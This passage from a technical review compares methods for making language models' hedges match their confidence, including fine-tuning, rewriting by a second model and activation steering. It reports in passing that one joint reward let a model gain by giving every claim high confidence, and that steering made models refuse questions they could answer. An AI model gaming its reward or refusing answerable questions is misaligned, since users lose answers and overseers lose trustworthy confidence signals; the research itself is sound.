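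There are also signs that the training didn't work properly on the Qwen models. On PopQA, the source of the training questions, cMFG* rose from 0.60 to 0.69 for Llama but only from 0.53 to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. Most of the improvement in the Qwen averages came from other tasks. If a method fails to improve hedging on the kind of question used in training, its effect on accuracy may be due more to a poor training run than to hedging.

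Other differences are less likely to explain the gap. The replication used a different system prompt from the one in training, and a language model judged accuracy. Both were true for all four models, so they can't easily explain why only two got worse. Eikema and colleagues started from models that had supervised fine-tuning but not the later training stages, and fully trained models may react differently.

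A useful control would be to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the same sampled replies without the hedges. If accuracy still fell to about 0.38, the hedges would not be the cause. Neither paper reports this test. Until someone runs it, a team can't assume that the small losses on OLMo2 will carry over to another model, even one of the same size. Llama's accuracy stayed at 0.31, but its individual answers may still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out.

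### Longer answers

A model writing a biography may make dozens of claims, and may be sure of only some of them. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train models to list their claims with a confidence score for each before writing the final answer. One stage of the training changes the confidence but not the claims.

For each prompt, the model writes four lists of claims with confidence scores, and the list whose scores fit the facts worst is selected. An automatic checker compares the claims in that list with evidence from the web. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then corrects the scores and the reasoning behind them, but is instructed not to change the claims. Supported claims get scores above 0.8, claims with inconclusive evidence get around 0.5, and unsupported claims get close to 0. Direct preference optimisation then trains the original model to favour the corrected list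 over the uncorrected one. Since both lists make the same claims, the main difference for the model to learn is the confidence.

Liu and Wang need a fact-checker for training because they aim for factual calibration. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also keeps the content fixed but aims for faithful calibration, so Eikema and colleagues needed only questions, the model's replies, and helper models to process them.

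The stage improved the confidence scores of Llama 3.1 8B on three tests of long answers. The last two columns give the chance that a true claim outscores a false one (guessing gives 0.5):

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 78.1% | 82.5% | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| LongFact | 83.7% | 89.8% | 0.598 | 0.656 |
| Biography | 49.2% | 64.7% | 0.618 | 0.688 |

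Accuracy on biographies rose by 15.5 points, even though the training pairs changed no claims. Liu and Wang suggest that better calibration also helps the model produce facts. But their system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the answer, so better confidence scores can raise accuracy even if the model generates the same claims. Suppose a model lists ten claims, five of them false, and gives them all a confidence of 0.9. If training lowers three of the false ones to 0.3, the final answer contains five true claims out of seven, and accuracy rises from 50% to 71%.

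The last stage does the reverse, rewarding the model for true claims without applying that reward to the confidence text. It brought accuracy to 84.4%, 90.2% and 65.9% on the three tests, and separation stayed close to its earlier level. When Liu and Wang instead trained for correct claims and good confidence scores together, about 95% of the scores were above 0.9. The model could get most of the reward by making more true claims and giving every claim high confidence.

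This is good evidence for training confidence and content separately, but it doesn't show that the claims stayed the same. Even with identical claims in each pair, training can change which claims the model makes on a new question. Checking this would require comparing the full lists of claims from before and after the confidence stage, including the claims that the filter removes. The published results for each stage don't include that comparison.

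## Editing finished answers with a second model

Fine-tuning can change the answer because it alters the model that writes the answer. An editing system starts after the model has finished its reply. It estimates how confident the reply should sound, then gives the text to a second model with instructions to change only the wording. A program can then compare the edited reply with the original and discard the edit if it changed the content.

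Two systems from 2026 use a second model to edit finished answers. Liu and colleagues aim for faithful calibration and train the answering model to score its own confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* aims for factual calibration. It leaves the answering model unchanged and corrects its confidence with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers.

### Training a model to score its own sentences

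In Liu and colleagues' system, the model writes a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each sentence. Fine-tuning on its own replies teaches it this format, and reinforcement learning then brings the scores closer to the model's intrinsic confidence. The model writes 32 replies to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more probable.

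Most of the reward depends on how well the score matches. For a one-sentence reply with stated confidence *c* and intrinsic confidence *g*, this part of the reward is

12 × [1 − (*c* − *g*)²].

A reply also earns 3 points for the correct format, 1 for a correct answer, and up to 1 for a score that is high when the answer is correct and low when it is wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's samples give a wrong name and 40% give the right one. A reply with the wrong name and a score of 0.6 earns 12 + 3 + 0 + 0.64, for a total of 15.64 points. A reply with the right name and a score of 0.9 earns 9 + 3 + 1 + 0.99, for a total of 13.99. Training would favour the wrong name with the well-matched score.

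The researchers added a second signal, which they call metacognitive feedback. After each reply, the model predicts how well its scores match its intrinsic confidence, and a program compares this with the share of scores that were within 0.1. The closeness of the prediction is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

If a reply's scores match better than the average for its group, training multiplies its credit for matching by 1 + *Z*. When every score matches, the multiplier is 1.96 if the model predicted 0.8 and 1.36 if it predicted 0.2.

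Average faithfulness on the cMFG* measure was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B with this signal and 0.77 without it. The gap was much larger for Qwen3-8B, at 0.83 with the signal and 0.51 without it. The researchers think the signal helps because predicting its own performance teaches a model to improve it, but the gain could also come from the multiplier giving more weight to matching. A test with a constant multiplier would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

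The reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions, and the researchers present the good scores on nine other tests as evidence that the skill generalises. But the earlier format training had used 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, along with confidence scores calculated from repeated samples. Without that step, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83, so some of the apparent generalisation probably came from practice on those tasks.

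### What the editor receives

The editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gets the original reply, a description of the target style and a list of hedges for each sentence. To match hedges to scores, Liu and colleagues averaged people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound, then grouped the phrases into intervals of 0.05. A sentence with a score of 0.62 comes with 20 phrases drawn at random from those whose average rating was between 0.60 and 0.65. When the editor had only five phrases to choose from, the edited Llama replies scored 0.77 for faithfulness instead of 0.82.

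The prompt requires the editor to remove any existing hedges, add one or more of the listed phrases, and avoid repetitive sentences. The editor must not add, remove or alter factual claims, but it may ignore "gibberish or nonsensical text", which the prompt doesn't define.

The editor's prompt also leaves out the question, which is a more serious gap. Without the question, the editor can't tell whether "may" in "The drug may cause headaches" expresses doubt or belongs to the answer, and the instruction to remove existing hedges makes it more likely to delete a "may" that belongs. A team could reduce this risk by adding the question to the prompt, along with a list of words the editor must not change.

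The published examples suit low confidence better than "unlikely" would. When the question is who produced the film "Compliance", one edited reply gives Magnolia Pictures as a best guess and adds "but I could easily be wrong". Another gives Sophia Lin, "though I'm not very confident in this answer". Both still offer a name as the answer. The names differ because the replies began as separate samples. The paper doesn't include the unedited replies, so readers can't check whether the editor changed any names.

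### Faithfulness before and after the edit

Editing hardly changed the average faithfulness of any of the four models:

| Model | Faithfulness of the scores | Faithfulness of the edited text | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after training | Accuracy listed after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
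| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Results on individual tests changed more, from a drop of 0.06 to a rise of 0.10, but these changes mostly cancelled out. The rises probably reflect how the chosen phrases happened to match the ratings of the model that judged the wording. The editor can't have improved the confidence estimates, since it had no new information about them.

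Liu and colleagues also tried editing in two passes, first revising each sentence separately and then smoothing the whole reply. This scored 0.80 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen3-8B, slightly below the single pass.

The choice of editor also made little difference. GPT-5 mini scored 0.79 on Llama's replies and 0.84 on Qwen3-8B's, while Qwen3-8B as the editor matched Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 0.82 and 0.83. Gemini also judged how confident all the edited replies sounded, so the similar scores help rule out the possibility that it favored its own edits.

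The baseline scores are less reliable. The paper lists a cMFG* score for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B on each of the ten tests. All ten are identical to the scores *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported for the older cMFG measure, using the best of several prompts for each test. The researchers probably reused those figures. The improvement is still large on the older measure, where the edited replies average 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the baseline.

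The three graduate students who found the edited replies more natural than replies from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also preferred them 95% of the time for helpfulness and 96% of the time for suiting the context. Each of the 120 comparisons included a description of the user, such as an undergraduate preparing for an exam or a doctoral student checking facts for a paper.

The study is good evidence that an editor can adapt hedges to an audience, but it compared the editor with a weak baseline, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which teaches a model to use a few fixed phrases. The students didn't compare the edited replies with the unedited ones. They were also told to ignore correctness, so their preferences don't show whether the edit kept the answer.

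### Whether the answers stayed the same

Liu and colleagues say that their system preserves accuracy, and overall it did. But Llama's accuracy rose by ten points, so the training stage must have changed some of its answers.

The effect is clearest when compared against the models that had already learned the scoring format, since they used the same prompt and wrote replies in the same form. From that baseline, reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.41 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.45 to 0.57. So at least 11 in every 100 answers for Llama and 12 in every 100 for Qwen3-8B went from wrong to right, and the total number of changed answers is probably higher.

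This was partly deliberate, since the reward includes a point for a correct answer. In an early experiment on PopQA, setting that part of the reward to zero lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.27. Rewarding correct answers makes sense for building a better model, but it encourages the model to change its answers.

Accuracy also depended on the training questions. When the researchers replaced PopQA with one of three other datasets, Qwen3-8B still scored 0.81 for faithfulness, but its accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.47, compared with 0.55 for the original model. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its correct answers. Accuracy was lower still, at 0.36, after training on PopQA questions chosen because the model's wording had matched its confidence poorly on them.

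The main text lists an accuracy of 0.23 for Qwen3-8B after training on randomly chosen PopQA questions. This is probably a misprint, because two tables in the appendix give 0.53 for the same set-up and the same values for the other scores.

The evidence on the editing stage is weaker. The paper lists the same accuracy before and after editing for all four models, but doesn't make clear whether the researchers graded the edited text again or repeated the earlier figures. The only difference is that Qwen3-1.7B's Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and correctness, rises from 0.22 to 0.23. The researchers may have recalculated something, or the change may be an error.

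Even grading the edited replies again would only measure net accuracy, which can stay the same when individual answers change. The researchers had both versions of every reply, so they could have asked a model whether each pair gave the same answer. Without that check, the strongest evidence that the editor kept the answers is that it was instructed to keep them.

A team that wants to keep its current model's answers could skip the training stage. It could estimate confidence from repeated samples, as the researchers did to calculate their training scores, and send the original reply straight to the editor. Each answer would take more compute, but the model's parameters would stay the same.

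### Correcting the confidence before the rewrite

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a similar system. It samples 20 replies to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the first reply in the largest group as the original answer. It then estimates a confidence for that answer and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. Finally, it looks up phrases that match the corrected confidence and has a model rewrite the answer.

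The method represents confidence as a range of values rather than a single number, because readers interpret the same hedge differently. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average confidence. The concentration, α + β, measures how tightly the values cluster around the mean.

These parameters can come from three sources. A panel of language models can score how confident the original wording sounds, or the system can use the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own words. The third source, which worked best, is agreement among the sampled replies. If 14 of the 20 replies fall into the largest group, α is 14 and β is 6, so the mean is 0.7 and the concentration is 20.

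The next step, Platt scaling, corrects the mean. If μ is the old mean and μ′ the new one, then

μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*),

where logit(μ) is the natural logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted *w* and *b* on 30% of each dataset, using answers marked right or wrong.

For example, a reply might have a mean of 0.85 and a concentration of 10, with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1. The logit of 0.85 is about 1.73. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.73, so the new mean is σ(0.73), or about 0.68. Equivalently, the odds of being right fall from 5.7:1 to about 2.1:1. The concentration stays at 10 because the right-or-wrong labels contain no information about how much readers should disagree. The curve therefore changes from Beta(8.5, 1.5) to about Beta(6.8, 3.2).

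The formula works poorly for unanimous samples. If all 20 replies agree, β would be zero, so the method sets it to one millionth, which gives a logit of about 17, compared with about 3 when 19 agree. Suppose unanimous answers are right 75% of the time. If *b* is zero, *w* must be about 0.065 for their confidence to be 0.75. An answer with 19 supporting replies then gets 0.55, and one with 11 gets 0.50. If the software follows the published formula, it may give nearly the same hedge to answers with very different support.

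### Finding the phrase and rewriting the reply

The system looks up hedges in a list built in advance, which ranges from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each phrase, gpt-oss-20b wrote 20 sentences from templates whose claims nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to each phrase's scores, which numbered up to 180.

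For a new reply, a program shortlists the 30 phrases whose means are closest to the corrected mean. It then picks the five whose whole curves fit best by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one curve into the other. In the example above, the program would look for phrases that sound about 68% confident and on which readers disagree by a similar amount. "It is Los Angeles" might become "It's probably Los Angeles."

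The rewriting model, again gpt-oss-20b, receives the reply and the five phrases with their curves, but not the question, so it has the same difficulty with words like "may" as the other editor. It might also drop the answer when it uses "I have no idea", at the bottom of the list, because that phrase is hard to combine with an answer.

### Better calibration and better separation

The researchers tested five open models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a given passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table compares the original replies, new replies to a prompt that asked for hedges, and replies edited to express confidence based on agreement among samples. The first three numeric columns show a version of expected calibration error, averaged over the five models. The last three show the chance that a right answer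 sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Error, original | Error, prompted | Error, edited | Separation, original | Separation, prompted | Separation, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

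Editing roughly halved the calibration error, while the prompt barely reduced it. The gains in separation were smaller, but they matter more to a reader deciding which answers to doubt.

A version that took its confidence from the original wording cut calibration error by 38% to 43% on the three tests but hardly changed separation, which rose from 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and fell by about 0.01 on the other two. The original replies had sounded too sure on average, so making them sound less sure overall reduced the error without helping anyone find the mistakes.

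The paper also proposes a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which is unrelated to faithful calibration. It starts with the curve for how confident a reply sounds, updates it with the fact that the answer was right or wrong, and measures how much the curve changed:

Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve, original curve).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a lower result means less surprise. When the confidence estimate came from agreement among samples, editing reduced this measure by 22% on MMLU and 66% on each of the other tests. But the measure also falls when readers disagree more about how sure a wrong answer sounds, so an ambiguous phrase can improve the score without helping readers judge whether the answer is right. Calibration error and separation are easier to interpret.

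The confidence became less accurate when it was put into words. After Platt scaling, the corrected numbers had an average calibration error of 0.06, while the sentences meant to express them averaged about 0.15. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.9 between the two, so replies with higher numbers nearly always sounded more confident. However, the correlation could be this high even if all the replies sounded somewhat too sure, or not sure enough.

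The same panel of models scored both the phrases for the list and the edited replies, so the results partly measure how well the editor matched that panel's judgments. The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings on one dataset. This is reassuring, although the panel's prompt included reference ratings from the same research.

### How much content the rewrite kept

To check whether the rewrites preserved content, the researchers used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. Each rewrite's score was the estimated probability that it followed from the original, plus half the probability that it was neutral, meaning that it neither followed from the original nor contradicted it. An unrelated statement could therefore get about half the maximum score. The published plot shows that the system preserved content better than the prompt that asked for hedges,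 and about as well as a simpler editor that received the target curve but no list of phrases.

The first result supports editing an answer over asking the question again. The prompted model wrote a new reply, so it could easily give a different answer, while the editor was given the original. The phrase list made the wording match the target confidence much more closely, but the second result suggests that it does little to keep the answer from changing.

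This was also a fairly easy test of whether the editing model leaves the answer unchanged, because the answers were so short. On MMLU, models were prompted to return only the letter of their choice, and on the other tests they wrote at most one sentence. A paragraph with several facts and qualifiers would give the editing model many more chances to alter the answer, but the paper doesn't test answers of that length.

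### Asking the model to revise its own answer

A cheaper option is to have the answering model do the editing. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tried a prompt that had a model answer a question, then revise the reply so that its wording reflected its uncertainty. They compared this with a basic instruction to express uncertainty, averaging cMFG scores over three sets of factual questions:

| Model | Basic instruction | Answer, then revise |
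|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Revision helped the two closed models but not the three open ones. The likely problem is that revising an answer doesn't give the model a new estimate of its confidence. Both editing systems supply an estimate, either from outside the conversation or from training, and then specify which words the editor should use to match it.

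The main method in *MetaFaith* uses a longer prompt. One model writes instructions that tell another to reflect on how sure it is and say so in words, and the same instructions are reused for every task. Liu and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that people preferred the results to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. The method needs no training and works on any model that follows instructions.

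The later tests by Liu and colleagues found a cost in accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the MetaFaith prompt | cMFG* before | cMFG* with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

All four models lost three or four points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with about 10,000 test questions per model. The prompt also asks for a succinct answer, which might hurt on mathematics problems, where writing out the steps helps. The baseline is uncertain here too, because according to the appendix the original models used the same prompt, yet the paper reports different scores for them.

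With this kind of prompt, larger models scored about the same as the small ones, and well below what the small ones scored after training and editing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 on cMFG*, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. All three were more accurate than any of the small models, with accuracies of 0.78, 0.72 and 0.69 respectively. The researchers turned off extended reasoning or set it as low as possible. All three models now have successors. The ranking depends on the measure, since Gemini 3 Flash came first on the older cMFG, with 0.59 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.54.

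The small models were trained and had their answers edited, while the large ones were only prompted, so these results don't show that small models estimate their own uncertainty better than large ones. A fairer comparison would estimate a large model's confidence from repeated samples and give its replies to the same editor. If the editor worked as well as it did for the small models, the large model's score should rise considerably without any training.

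### When a second model is worth the trouble

The strongest practical argument for an editor is that a hospital and a trivia app can use the same answering model with different style descriptions. An editor also works with closed models, since it needs only the text and a confidence estimate. The training stage that Liu and colleagues use needs access to the model's parameters, but the sampling method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does not.

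If the product keeps the original reply, it can retry the edit or show the original when a check finds that the edit changed a name or dropped a qualifier. A fine-tuned model writes the hedged reply directly, so there is no original to fall back on.

The number of model calls per answer depends mainly on where the confidence estimate comes from. Once trained, the system from Liu and colleagues needs one call to write the scored reply and another to edit it. The best version of *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* samples 20 replies, groups them and then rewrites one, which takes about 22 calls. Either way, the edited version can't appear until the original reply is complete, which is a drawback for a chatbot that normally displays text as it writes.

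An editor also can't repair a bad confidence estimate, such as one based on 20 samples that all give Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the editor replaces Sydney with Canberra, the user gets a better answer, but the editor was supposed to change only the tone. Developers who want such corrections should make them in a separate step before estimating confidence, because the estimate for Sydney doesn't apply to Canberra.

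## Changing the hedging through the model's internal activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, making the reply more or less hedged without a second model to edit it afterwards. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its strength can vary from question to question. But it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give.

### Finding a direction for hedging

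A language model represents each token of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers update in turn before the model picks the next token. Some properties of a text, such as its sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations. Pushing the activations along such a direction strengthens the property. Ji and colleagues, whose listener-based definition of verbal uncertainty appeared earlier, looked for a direction that controls hedging.

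They first asked a model many questions and told it to hedge when unsure. Llama 3.1 70B scored how uncertain the answers sounded, and the researchers used the scores to form two groups of questions, one with very uncertain answers and one with plain answers. For each question, they recorded the activations at its last token, just before the model began to reply. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

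*r* = average of *h*(*x*) over uncertain questions − average of *h*(*x*) over certain questions,

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for question *x*. They then rescaled *r* to a length of 1. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the activations of every token:

*h*(*x*) ← *h*(*x*) + α × *r*.

A positive α should add hedging and a negative α should remove it. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for the uncertain questions and (3, 2) for the certain ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling. With α = 0.5, activations of (4, 7) would become (4.5, 7). In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers made this change in layers 15 to 31.

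They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. In all three models, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters from the middle layers onward, and the three datasets produced similar directions. Adding the direction made answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A larger α had a larger effect. A direction calculated from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

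This is good evidence that a single direction can raise or lower verbal uncertainty, but that direction may also encode other properties. The two groups contained different questions, rather than the same questions answered in two tones, so the difference between them may partly reflect how obscure the questions were.

A bigger problem is that the direction probably captures the difference between answering and refusing at least as much as the difference between a plain answer and a hedged one. For the calibration experiments, a question needed an average verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 to count as uncertain. Under the scoring prompt, an answer beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets only 0.4, while "I don't know" gets 1.0, so a question could hardly average 0.9 unless the model mostly declined to answer it.

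### How hedging relates to uncertainty about meaning

Ji and colleagues compared verbal uncertainty with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy:

semantic uncertainty = −(sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*),

where *p* is the share of answers in a group. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ. Llama's answers about a famous piece of music in the opera *The Tsar Sultan* reached that maximum. One of the ten correctly named "Flight of the Bumblebee".

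Across the three datasets, the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.32 for Qwen2.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.60 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals account for part of the mismatch. A model that says "I don't know" ten times has no semantic uncertainty but the maximum verbal uncertainty, and Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused 31% of the PopQA questions. But the model also stated many wrong answers plainly even though its samples disagreed, and the researchers wanted to add hedges to those.

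### What calibration costs

Their method sets a separate strength for each question:

α(*x*) = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

with semantic uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If ten samples form five pairs, semantic uncertainty is ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70. With a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, α would be 0.6. The method sets negative values to zero, so it can add doubt but never remove an unnecessary hedge.

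The table shows averages over the three datasets. A confident error is a wrong answer that sounds sure. Almost no wrong answers were hedged before steering. The third column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many were hedged afterwards.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
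| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell substantially, and the share of correct answers fell by at most about two percentage points. However, much of the improvement came from refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points. Hedged errors account for only 3.4 of those points, and the other 6.7 are wrong answers the model no longer gave. Those 6.7 points and the 2.1-point drop in correct answers add up to the 8.8-point rise in refusals. Refusals also account for about two thirds of Mistral's improvement, but less than half of the improvement in the other two models.

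Changing the activations often turned answers to difficult questions into refusals. On PopQA, Mistral's refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. A user may well prefer a refusal to a confident mistake, but someone who asked only for a change of tone no longer gets an answer.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same strength. On TriviaQA, this cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction, so the random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction. On the other two datasets, they achieved less than half. The random vectors barely changed how uncertain the wrong answers sounded, so they probably worked mainly by changing or removing answers. Some of the real direction's benefit may have come from the same effect. Measuring how much would require comparing each answer with its original, but the researchers published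 only overall rates.

### When a hedge becomes a refusal

One published example compares Llama's replies at three strengths. Asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River, Llama originally replied, "The other river is the Harlem River." At α = 0.14, the reply expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem, and added that some people consider it a strait. At 0.70, it expressed doubt and named the Harlem without the addition. At 1.4, the reply became a statement that Llama could not verify the third river's name. Only the middle setting made the answer sound less confident without adding a claim or removing the correct answer.

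A poor estimate of uncertainty can also make the model refuse to answer. Before steering, Llama's published samples all correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, but they differed on details such as the jockey. These differences raised semantic uncertainty to 1.83, and the steered model declined to answer, giving its lack of "real-time data access" as the reason. Measuring agreement on the horse's name alone would have avoided this.

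Other evidence connects low confidence with refusal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining to answer. They built a steering vector from questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and questions where that preference was weak. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

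The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence end and 53.7% at the high-confidence end. But it declined more questions at the low-confidence end, so it answered only about 20% of all questions correctly there, compared with about 50% at the high-confidence end. Looking only at answered questions would make it seem that lowering confidence had helped. The experiment doesn't show whether milder steering would have produced hedges instead of refusals, because the vector came from a contrast that involved declining and the model replied with a single number.

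Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then choose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer. If confidence and willingness to answer are this closely linked inside a model, some refusals may be hard to avoid when steering, even with a better direction.

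A team could still reduce them by building the uncertain group only from replies that both hedge and give an answer, though Ji and colleagues don't report trying this. Capping α would also help, as would returning the original reply whenever steering removes the answer.

### Steering individual features

A direction can mix several things, so some researchers steer smaller components. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's computation into many features. They looked for features in Qwen3-4B that were more active when the evidence was incomplete and that pushed the model toward words such as "might".

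The test stories described, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes and ruled out one or two of them. If two boxes remained, the correct answer was that the pencil "might" be in the blue one. In 34 such cases, the model had wrongly committed to an answer. Boosting the 20 strongest uncertainty features to 2.5 times their usual level corrected 32 of these. Suppressing the same features in stories where the model had hedged correctly cut correct hedging from 99% to 0%. But suppressing the top 20 certainty features did not make the model hedge where it had been rightly certain. In this model, plain statements seem to be the default, and a small set of features produces the hedges.

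The same features can also produce refusals. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, tripling the features' activity turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know". That was the right reply in these stories, but the same change would remove the answer from an ordinary factual reply. The boost corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings.

On a separate set of questions about everyday possibilities, the boost changed replies in three ways. A reply about starting a fire with kindling went from "someone can" to "someone could". One about chopping a carrot with a sword went from "it's certainly possible" to "an unusual and impractical scenario". A third went from a statement that someone could technically eat soup using a bucket to a description of the question as playful or hypothetical. Mazzaccara and colleagues present these as different forms the change can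 take, and do not say that each needs a stronger boost than the last. But replies about improbable events became less certain overall as the boost increased.

Only the first of these is close to a change of tone, and even that is debatable. The question was whether someone could start a fire with kindling, so "can" is part of the answer by van Elswyk's test. The carrot reply now addresses whether the act is practical rather than whether it is possible, and the soup reply is no longer a yes.

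Different kinds of doubt may also have different directions. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It derives a direction for each from words that express doubt or certainty, without any example questions. Steering along these directions could make models hesitate even on simple questions.

More specific directions might give better control, but they can also make the model state a reason for doubt, and that reason may be wrong. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model originally found no ambiguity in a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. After the researchers added an ambiguity vector, it said the phrase "current Dalai Lama" could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, although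 the word "current" settles which one the question means. Saying "I'm not sure" would have changed only the tone, but this reply also makes a doubtful claim about the question.

### Steering only the confidence statement

A safer approach is to steer the model separately from the process that produces the answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) ran the model twice on each problem. In one run, the model solved the problem without steering. In the other, they told it not to solve the problem, only to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they steered that rating.

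To choose the steering strength for each problem, they first estimated how likely the model was to solve it, using a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's activations. They then looked up the strength that would, on average, produce a rating equal to that estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B.

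The steering can't change the answer here because it isn't applied during the run that writes the answer. When the model instead rated its confidence first and then solved the problem in the same run, stronger steering of the confidence lowered its accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also found that stated confidence and accuracy correspond to almost unrelated directions in Qwen2.5 7B. The cosine similarity between them was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The activations contained a useful estimate of whether the model would be right, but its stated confidence barely reflected it. This suggests that someone could change the stated confidence without disturbing that estimate. However, the single run lost accuracy, so perpendicular directions don't guarantee that accuracy will be preserved.

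A drawback of separate runs is that the confidence rating applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If OLMo2 named Bryan Elsley in one sample and Roger Michell in another, both names would get the same confidence. A product may also not need the steering, because the probe has already estimated the confidence. A program could use that estimate to look up a matching hedge without making the model state the number.

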